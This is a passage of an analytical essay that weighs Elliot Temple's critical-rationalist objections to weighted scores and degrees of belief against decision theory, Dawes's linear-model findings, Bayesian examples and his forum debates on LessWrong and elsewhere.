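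Temple replied that people should first ask whether a method works at all, and only then whether it avoids mediocrity. A better answer follows from his own advice. If the chooser requires 50 of y, only D passes. A donor could also maximise lives saved per dollar and treat honesty and legality as pass or fail. Temple accepts such cost-benefit ratios. For example, a plan that helps 300 people for $100 beats one that helps 500 people for $200, because it helps 3 people per dollar instead of 2.5.

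A near miss is harder for Temple to handle. Suppose option D scores (3.9, 60, 70) and the chooser still requires 4 of x. The chooser is right to reject D if x is the thickness of a rope that snaps below 4, but if 4 was only a round number, they have given up a large gain over a tenth of a unit. Temple would let them criticise the threshold and change it, but they would notice the mistake by comparing what they gained and lost by rejecting D.

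The 2026 reader imagined two houses that both have four bedrooms and a fifteen-minute commute, and suggested using a swimming pool as the tie-break. Temple would either be indifferent between the houses or add the pool to the purpose. When the houses differ in only one feature, looking for "four bedrooms, a short commute and a pool" leads to the same house as the tie-break. If one house has the pool and the other has a better garden, the chooser has the same problem as with A and C.

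In another LessWrong discussion, a reader argued that different statistical models of the same data involve different trade-offs, with no natural line between a slightly worse model that fails and a slightly better one that succeeds. The reader also asked whether putting $14,999 into a retirement fund was really a different solution from putting in $15,000.

Temple answered that it depends on how a person specifies the problem. A saver can decide to care only about steps of $500, and a statistician can set a cutoff, such as 99% confidence. If the aim is the highest value of something, anything below the highest known value fails. The reader pointed out that searching for a higher value uses resources, and asked when to stop. Temple said to guess, and to criticise the guess. He accepted scores built from several factors, as with car rankings, provided that people first judge, yes or no, that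 the score suits the situation.

Given this last concession, somebody could build a weighted score, look for a decisive criticism of the plan "take whatever scores highest", find none, and follow the plan with Temple's approval. The dispute that still remains is about how often such a plan survives criticism, and Temple thinks it rarely does.

### Utility and health weights

Another forum reader agreed that nobody can add price to deliciousness, but said that people can add utilities, which are how much they value each thing. In the reader's view, the utility of buying an apple is roughly the enjoyment minus the cost, and where factors interact, as the ingredients of a muffin do, people can multiply or use some other formula. Temple restated this view and asked whether people know the utility of an outcome first or work it out from the factors. The reader said that something in the brain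 assigns utility to outcomes, and that reasoning then finds ways to reach them.

Another reader described how health economists combine factors. One questionnaire, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and grades each from 1 for no problems to 3 for extreme ones. A person in state 21232 has extreme pain and some trouble walking, for example. Researchers might ask people how many years in perfect health would be as good as ten years in moderate pain, instead of adding the digits. If the answer is eight, moderate pain gets a weight of 8/10, or 0.8. They can also ask what risk of immediate death a person would accept in exchange for perfect health over the same period. If the person would accept at most a 20% risk, the weight is again 0.8.

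Temple objected that these methods only record comparisons people already know how to make and don't explain how they make them. That is true, but the weights aren't arbitrary, because researchers can check one method against another. The two often give different weights, and the gamble's are usually higher, partly because people dislike risking death. Temple could fairly cite that as evidence that the numbers are rough. His own method also depends on knowledge people already have, because nobody can say that 5 of y is enough without knowing what y is worth to them.

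### When preferences can be added

Mathematicians have worked out when a sum is legitimate. The results belong to conjoint measurement, which Duncan Luce and John Tukey founded under that name in *Simultaneous Conjoint Measurement* (1964), and to multi-attribute utility theory, which applies similar mathematics to decisions. They start from a person's ranking of every possible combination of x, y and z, without any points. A sum represents that ranking if there are three functions u, v and w such that the person ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when its total is at least as large:

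u(x) + v(y) + w(z) ≥ u(x′) + v(y′) + w(z′)

When three or more factors matter, the main condition is that the trade-offs a person would accept among some factors don't depend on the levels of the others. Muffin ingredients violate this condition, because extra flour is worth little without eggs. The ranking must also be complete and consistent, the person must be able to offset a change in one factor by adjusting another, and no difference may be infinitely more important than another. With only two factors, there must be a further consistency condition. If these conditions hold, the functions exist and are unique apart from the choice of zero points and a common unit.

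So a person doesn't need to know the exchange rates before starting, because they can be derived from the ranking. The rates can also change with the amounts, which answers Temple's complaint that a fixed weight ignores diminishing returns. But if too little x is a real dealbreaker, so that no amount of y could make up for it, the offsetting condition fails and the theorem no longer guarantees a sum.

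People can trade off factors without building a score. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making and Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Wallenius et al., 2008) mentions a technique called even swaps, which works on Temple's table. The chooser first decides how much y they would give up to raise A's x from 3 to 4. If they say one unit, A is as good as (4, 7, 5). They then decide how much more y they would give up to raise z from 5 to 7. If they say two units, A is as good as (4, 5, 7). C is (4, 6, 7), which is the same except for one more unit of y, so C wins. If the chooser had offered only half a unit each time, A would have won.

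Temple is right that no general rate converts cuteness into dollars for everybody in every context, but it doesn't follow that one person can't combine them for one decision. Temple can still object that mathematics doesn't determine what anyone should prefer. That is a weaker objection than saying the two factors can't be added.

### How well simple sums perform

In the comments on his article, Temple also claimed that weighted approaches work in practice only if people unknowingly use a different process within them that does work. His main exception is chess. The programs he describes count a rook as 5 pawns, a queen as 9.75 and a knight as 3.25, add small amounts for mobility, and beat the best humans by combining this sum with looking many moves ahead. Temple thinks this succeeds because chess is narrow, and almost nothing outside the game matters.

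In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes examined weighted sums whose weights nobody had fitted to the data. In one example, eighty judges predicted the first-year grades of ninety psychology graduate students from ten factors, including test scores and ratings by peers. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Putting the ten factors on a common scale and weighting them equally produced a correlation of 0.60. Even random weights did better than the judges, as long as each had the right sign.

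Dawes also reported a study of 42 couples in which researchers subtracted how often each couple argued from how often they had sex. Of the 30 happy couples, 28 had sex at least as often as they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex. The researchers gave arguments and sex equal weight, though nobody had worked out how many arguments offset having sex once.

These results count against Temple's claim. If a weighted sum only restated the chooser's intuition in numbers, it couldn't beat the intuition of eighty judges by so much. The results also weaken the complaint that weights are arbitrary, since in such cases a wide range of weights gives similar answers. Dawes thought that people are good at choosing which factors to look at and bad at combining them. The first half of that gives Temple some support, because somebody still has to choose the factors by other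 means. Weighted sums work best when more of a factor is better whatever the levels of the others, and a factor with a sharp breakpoint may need different treatment.

Researchers can check a predicted grade against the actual one, but they have no similar check for the choice of a pet. Dawes described one dispute over values, about which bullets the Denver police should use. Ballistics experts rated bullets for stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders, and the researchers gave the three factors equal weight. All sides accepted the winning bullet, but it was better than the police's existing bullet on all three factors, so the case doesn't show that the weights settled a hard trade-off.

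Later work also gives non-compensatory rules some support. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999), in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, compared methods on twenty real data sets by using each to predict which of two things, such as two cities or two schools, scored higher on some measure. A rule that goes through the factors in order of past accuracy and decides on the first one that separates the pair was right about 71% of the time on new cases. Equal weights scored 69%, and weights fitted by regression scored 68%. Ignoring most of the factors therefore lost no accuracy, as Temple would hope, but the weighted sums he says cannot work came within three percentage points.

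## How to act under uncertainty without degrees of belief

People often have to act before they know the facts, and rationalist readers think this requires degrees of belief. Temple thinks people can act well without them and still use probability.

Temple accepts probabilities of events, such as a die landing on six, but rejects probabilities of theories, such as quantum mechanics being true. In 2011 he told a LessWrong reader that it makes sense to assign a probability to an event when people lack some of the information that would determine the outcome. He said nobody has a non-arbitrary way to assign a probability to a theory.

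An idea can also be about a probability. Someone who has rolled a die without looking can accept "there is an 83% chance that it shows 1 to 5", but shouldn't claim to know that it shows 1 to 5 while adding that they might be wrong. In 2017, Temple called "the probability OF an idea" a mistake and "an idea ABOUT a probability" fine.

### The masked man and the jewellery shop

Damián Gil, a reader of the 2017 announcement, tested this with a story from E. T. Jaynes's textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. One night a policeman hears a burglar alarm and sees a masked man crawl out of a jewellery shop's broken window with a bag of jewels. The man is probably a burglar, but he might be the shop's owner, who was walking home from a masquerade party when a passing truck threw a stone through the window, and who went in to protect his stock. Gil asked which hypothesis Temple's philosophy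 supports. Gil himself would roughly estimate the probability of each, then detain the man.

Temple thought this was a bad example, because the policeman can look up who owns the shop. Gil answered that the policeman has to decide now, in the street, and that if Temple accepts an 83% chance for the die, he should also let the policeman think "he's over 95% likely to be a burglar" and act on it. Temple replied that the 83% is part of the idea, like the cow's weight. Gil said the policeman would then accept both that there is a 99% chance of a burglar and that there is a 1% chance of a partygoer, and detain the man because 99 is more than 1, which Gil considered his own reasoning in more words.

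Another member of the list, who signed as GISTE, suggested changing the problem to what the policeman should do while he can't tell whether the man is a thief. GISTE's answer was to detain him and check. Gil asked why that was better than presuming him innocent and letting him go, since nobody would detain a man with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being guilty. GISTE called that case too vague to discuss. An anonymous member gave a better answer by imagining 100,000 people found in the same circumstances. The policeman should arrest the man if 90,000 of them are robbers, but not if only five are.

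Suppose, with made-up figures, that releasing a burglar costs 10, detaining an innocent man costs 1, and the other outcomes cost nothing. To find an action's expected loss, multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability and add the results. For the man at the shop:

Detain: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Release: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

For the one-in-a-trillion suspect, the expected loss is almost exactly 1 for detaining him and a hundred-billionth for releasing him. The two expected losses are equal when the chance of guilt is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

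That 9% is a breakpoint in Temple's sense. "Detain and check" passes for the man at the shop and fails for the other suspect, and both verdicts are yes or no. But the policeman needs the probability to reach them, because the plan is the same in both cases and would find out who owns the shop equally well. In the extreme case he could decide without a number, by pointing out that nothing connects the suspect to a crime. To separate a 5% suspect from a 15% one, he has to estimate how many such people are guilty.

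Gil also asked how much doubt a court should accept before imprisoning someone. If the harm of imprisoning an innocent man is set at 1,000 instead of 1, the breakpoint rises to just over 99%. So the policeman should detain the 99% suspect, but a court with no further evidence should narrowly decline to imprison him. This fits Temple's view well, since the same evidence leads to different verdicts for different purposes.

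So Gil and Temple can agree about what the policeman should do and which number he should use. Gil takes the number to be how strongly the policeman believes that this man is a burglar, while Temple takes it to be an estimate of what share of people found like this are burglars. The numbers match here because a Bayesian who knows only that frequency would set the credence equal to it.

Rejecting degrees of belief does make a difference when there is no population to count. In 2011 a LessWrong reader asked Temple to imagine a plague with two possible explanations, and factories that have time to make only one cure. The cure for the simpler explanation saves 100 lives if that explanation is true, and the other cure saves 200 if the more complex one is true. A Bayesian makes the first cure if the credence in the simpler explanation is above two thirds, the point at which both cures have the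 same expected number of lives saved (100 × 2/3 = 200 × 1/3). Temple said that people should explain why each option is a good idea, and that the example didn't have enough detail for an answer. More detail might refute one explanation. If it doesn't do so in time, the best choice depends on how likely each explanation is to be true, which is the kind of probability Temple rejects.

### Drug trials and loaded dice

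Gil's next example was a pair of drug trials. In one, drug A cures 10 patients out of 50 and drug B cures 5 out of 50. In the other, drug C cures 1,000 out of 5,000 and drug D cures 500 out of 5,000. A scientist concludes that A is better than B and that C is better than D, but is more confident in the second conclusion. Gil asked whether the scientist was wrong.

Justin Mallone, another member of the list, answered that a sample is either large enough to draw a conclusion from or it isn't. If 500 patients are enough, so are 501 and 10,000. But the scientist has a point, because if the drugs in each trial were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six in the small trial and practically never in the large one.

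Gil then imagined a parent whose son is dying, with no doctor available and two drugs in the room. The only trial tested each drug on one patient, and only drug A cured its patient. Any parent would use drug A, although nobody would license a drug on such evidence. Mallone later agreed that there is no "magic threshold", and said he had meant a sample size below which people have a criticism of relying on the study. That size can depend on the purpose, so his answer could allow the parent to rely on the trial. But the parent's criticism of drug B, that it is less likely to work, again depends on probability.

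Temple asked what difference a degree of confidence makes. If a man in a casino keeps rolling sixes, the staff have to decide whether to accuse him yet, based on statistics, company policy and the risk of violence. They don't also have to decide how confident they are. Until they know more, they should accept only that he might be a cheater, and the reasons for thinking so. Gil replied that anybody might be a cheater, so that is as true after two sixes as after a hundred.

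Suppose one player in a thousand uses a die that always lands on six, and the rest play fair. A player who rolls four sixes in a row has a 56% chance of being a cheater. The chance rises to 89% after five sixes and 98% after six. Temple could accept these figures as facts about a population of players, and he is right that the staff need them only to act. But the staff can't work out when to act from "he might be a cheater."

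### Does every probability need another behind it?

Temple's most ambitious argument against assigning probabilities to theories is that it leads to the same regress as other attempts at justification. In *Popperian Decision making*, he imagines somebody who gives a theory a probability of 99.999%. If that figure is wrong, the true one could be anything, so they need to justify it. They say the figure is 99.99999% likely to be correct, and then have to justify that number too. Temple thinks that even if they stopped after many steps, the theory would have very little probability left, because any step might fail. In the thread *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*, he described it as 99%, then 99% of that, and so on. Multiplying 69 such factors gives slightly less than one half.

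David Hume similarly argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that people should correct each judgement for their own tendency to make mistakes, then correct the correction, and so on until no belief remains. People keep their beliefs anyway, and Hume concluded that belief depends more on feeling and habit than on reasoning. Temple concludes that people should stop trying to justify beliefs.

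The weak step is the multiplication. If somebody gives a claim a 99% probability and thinks that figure is 99% likely to be right, 0.99 × 0.99 is the probability that the figure is right and the claim is true. But the claim can also be true when the figure is wrong. If q is its probability in that case, then:

P(claim) = 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × q

With q at 0.5, the answer is about 0.985. Multiplying alone sets q to zero, which assumes that a claim must be false whenever somebody has misjudged its probability. Temple could reply that a fresh 1% doubt at every level would still eventually pull the answer towards q. That would be a real problem for Bayesians, even though the probability wouldn't fall to zero.

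LessWrong member Manfred first answered that the doubts alternate in direction and shrink, so the series converges. Temple correctly objected that learning an estimate is wrong doesn't tell you whether to raise or lower it. Manfred's better answer was that a probability can be an average over everything a person is unsure about. For example, a person who doesn't know how a die is loaded gives a four a probability of 1/6. That figure is probably wrong for that die, but the person doesn't know whether it is too high or too low.

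For example, suppose the die lands on four either a quarter of the time or a twelfth of the time, and the two are equally likely. The average, 1/6, already includes the doubt about the loading, so there is no reason to multiply by that doubt again. The doubt does affect what a person learns from a roll, since one four would raise the chance of another to 5/24.

But this average depends on treating the two loadings as equally likely, and Temple can ask what justifies that assumption. Another participant in *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* accepted that the reasoning has to stop at a first prior, a probability assigned before any evidence. Temple's own starting points are no better justified, and his regress argument doesn't show that Bayesian probabilities shrink to zero.

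### What the theorems establish

Other readers argued that anyone who acts sensibly is in effect already using probabilities. One cited the complete class theorem, a result in statistics about which decision rules are worth considering. For example, suppose that 80% of burglars wear masks and 10% of shop owners leaving at night do. The policeman has four possible policies. The table gives the average loss for each, calculated from the same losses as before.

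| Policy | If the man is a burglar | If the man is the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Detain everyone | 0 | 1 |
| Detain only the masked | 2 | 0.1 |
| Detain only the unmasked | 8 | 0.9 |
| Release everyone | 10 | 0 |

Detaining only the unmasked is a bad policy whatever the share of burglars, because detaining only the masked does better in both columns. The other three policies are admissible, meaning that no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some. Each is also best for some prior. Releasing everyone is best if burglars make up less than about 1.2% of the men the policeman meets, detaining only the masked is best between 1.2% and 31%, and detaining everyone is best above that.

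The theorem generalises this. Under certain mathematical conditions, every admissible policy is one that a Bayesian with some prior would choose, or a limit of such policies. That is a serious reason to check yes-or-no rules against expected losses. But the theorem doesn't determine which prior the policeman should use, and he can follow the rule "detain anyone in a mask" without having a credence.

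Temple asked for the proof, and the reader pointed him to a textbook, which he ordered. He also asked why people should judge actions only by their consequences. The reader admitted having no argument for this, but said they had never found anything else about an action that they cared about. Temple added that expected utility takes people's preferences as given, so it can't help them decide which preferences to have.

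A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose the policeman would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the man is a burglar, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if he isn't. He would pay $1.20 and get back $1 either way. To avoid such losses, he has to set prices that follow the rules of probability. Paying 99 cents for the first ticket and 1 cent for the second follows those rules, but so does the reverse, so he can't use the argument to work out how likely the man is to be a burglar.

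Temple did not object to betting on events. He said nobody can settle a bet on a theory, because a fallibilist never learns the final truth. He is right that no bookmaker could safely pay out on "all ravens are black". But people have to act on theories, and in the plague example they find out whether the cure worked.

Solomonoff induction is an attempt to specify the prior. The hypotheses are computer programs, and each extra binary digit in a program roughly halves its starting weight. Bayes' theorem then adjusts the weights to fit the evidence. A reader called benelliott defended it in *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* by pointing out that it does worse than any rival predictor by at most a constant factor, which depends on the rival's complexity. If a program of ten binary digits can describe the rival, the factor is about 1,000, however much data comes in. This guarantee covers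 every rival that a computer could run.

Temple objected that infinitely many hypotheses fit any evidence, so each would have only an infinitesimal probability. Benelliott replied that the simplest could get 50%, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on, which adds up to 100%. Temple then asked whether evidence could change the order of hypotheses that predicted it equally well, which it can't. The probabilities of "all ravens are black" and "all ravens are black until next Tuesday" keep the same ratio until Tuesday, so a Bayesian's preference for the first comes entirely from the prior.

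In September 2020, posting on LessWrong as curi, Temple asked why simplicity in computer code should match simplicity in English. He argued that people trust short explanations mostly because of their experience with English. The guarantee doesn't resolve this question, because it concerns total performance over a long run, not whether the first preferences are right.

### Humanity's chance of surviving the century

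In 2011 a LessWrong reader asked for a case where Popperian and Bayesian reasoning lead to different conclusions. Temple's example was the claim that humanity has a 50% chance of surviving the next century, which Deutsch criticises in *The Beginning of Infinity*. Survival depends on people's choices, which depend on what they know. Nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, even probabilistically, because anyone who knew the contents and effects of future knowledge would already have it. Temple called such estimates prophecy and said they tend to be pessimistic because they leave out future discoveries.

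Humanity's survival is an event, not a theory, so Temple's first distinction doesn't rule out the estimate. He needs the extra argument about knowledge, and that argument claims too much. As another reader pointed out, someone who can't predict Garry Kasparov's next chess move can still predict that he will win. But Kasparov has a long record of winning, and there is no similar record of civilisations surviving a century with modern technology. Temple has good reason to distrust the figure of 50%, but he hasn't shown that nobody can make a useful estimate.

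The first reader also asked what calculation a Popperian would do before gambling with six billion lives. Temple answered with the example of deciding whether to build more nuclear power plants. People would propose "yes" and "no", reject a bare "yes" for lacking an explanation, and move on to something like "yes, because nuclear power plants are safe, clean, and efficient". He said this process involves no calculation. But calling a plant safe means a serious accident is unlikely, and the likelihood of an accident also depends on what the plant's future operators will know and do.

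### A program that predicts letters

In 2026 a LessWrong reader challenged Temple's claim that induction cannot possibly work. The reader claimed only that induction can predict better than chance, and posted a short program as proof. The program counts which letter follows each pair of letters in a text, then predicts the letter that has most often followed the latest pair.

The reader had earlier used the sequence "aaabaaabaaab" as an example. After "aa", the next letter is "a" half the time and "b" half the time. The program breaks the tie in favour of "a", so it gets three of every four letters right as the pattern continues. If it looked at the last three letters instead of two, it would get every letter right.

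Temple answered that this wasn't how anyone does science or philosophy, and that if there are many such programs, people need a way to choose between them. He also said the reader hadn't defined induction. The reader replied that Temple hadn't defined conjecture and refutation any better, and that they had never claimed to him that induction explains all of science.

The reader is right that the program is a definite procedure for going from observed cases to unobserved ones, and that it beats guessing when the pattern continues. It is also the kind of worked example that Temple had long asked for. But somebody had to decide how many letters the program should look at, and that decision determines which patterns it can find. A Popperian could call the choice a conjecture. Another program could try different lengths and keep the one that predicts best, but somebody would still have to decide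 which lengths and kinds of pattern to try. So Temple's question about which patterns to use remains, but his claim that induction cannot work at all is too strong.

### How the debates ended

The 2011 LessWrong discussions changed some minds slightly. One participant in *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism* came to think the two philosophies could complement each other. The reader who had quoted the complete class theorem said they were starting to like what they heard of Popper, but still thought the theorems made other kinds of thinking unnecessary in principle. The reader who had asked about gambling with lives refused to continue without an example they could argue about productively.

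In 2017 Gil listed four statements, including that larger samples justify more confidence, and asked Temple and Mallone whether they agreed, disagreed or found them meaningless. Neither answered at first, and Gil said that he would leave and that he was losing confidence in their intellectual honesty. Temple replied that it wasn't his job to answer every question, and invited Gil to criticise passages from his published work. Mallone then answered one of the four statements, which was about thresholds. A week later, having heard nothing more from Gil, Temple wrote that Gil's behaviour seemed dishonest.

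Another LessWrong reader ended a debate by complaining that under these rules, whoever keeps adding arguments longest wins. The reader also compared doing without probabilities to counting with only "zero", "one", "a few" and "many", because people can often tell a one-in-ten chance of being wrong from a one-in-a-million chance. A defender of critical rationalism replied that the reader hadn't studied the existing answers and that theories, unlike events, don't have probabilities.

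LessWrong's moderators banned Temple's curi account for two years in September 2020, announcing it in the *Open and Welcome Thread September 2020* (2020). Max Kaye, who discussed the ban with Temple, objected that the moderators hadn't warned Temple first. Temple announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that he was quitting the forum because of a licensing rule that took effect in December 2022. His score there was 306, while one of his LessWrong profile pages shows −931. These scores combine readers' reactions to everything he posted, including pieces on blackmail and social dynamics, so they are not evidence for or against this argument.

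In the 2026 discussion, Temple asked the reader with the letter-predicting program to choose one published version of induction for them to examine, and offered to put in the effort to reach a conclusion. The reader replied that more than one version worked, that the program was one of them, and that they had no further interest in Critical Fallibilism.
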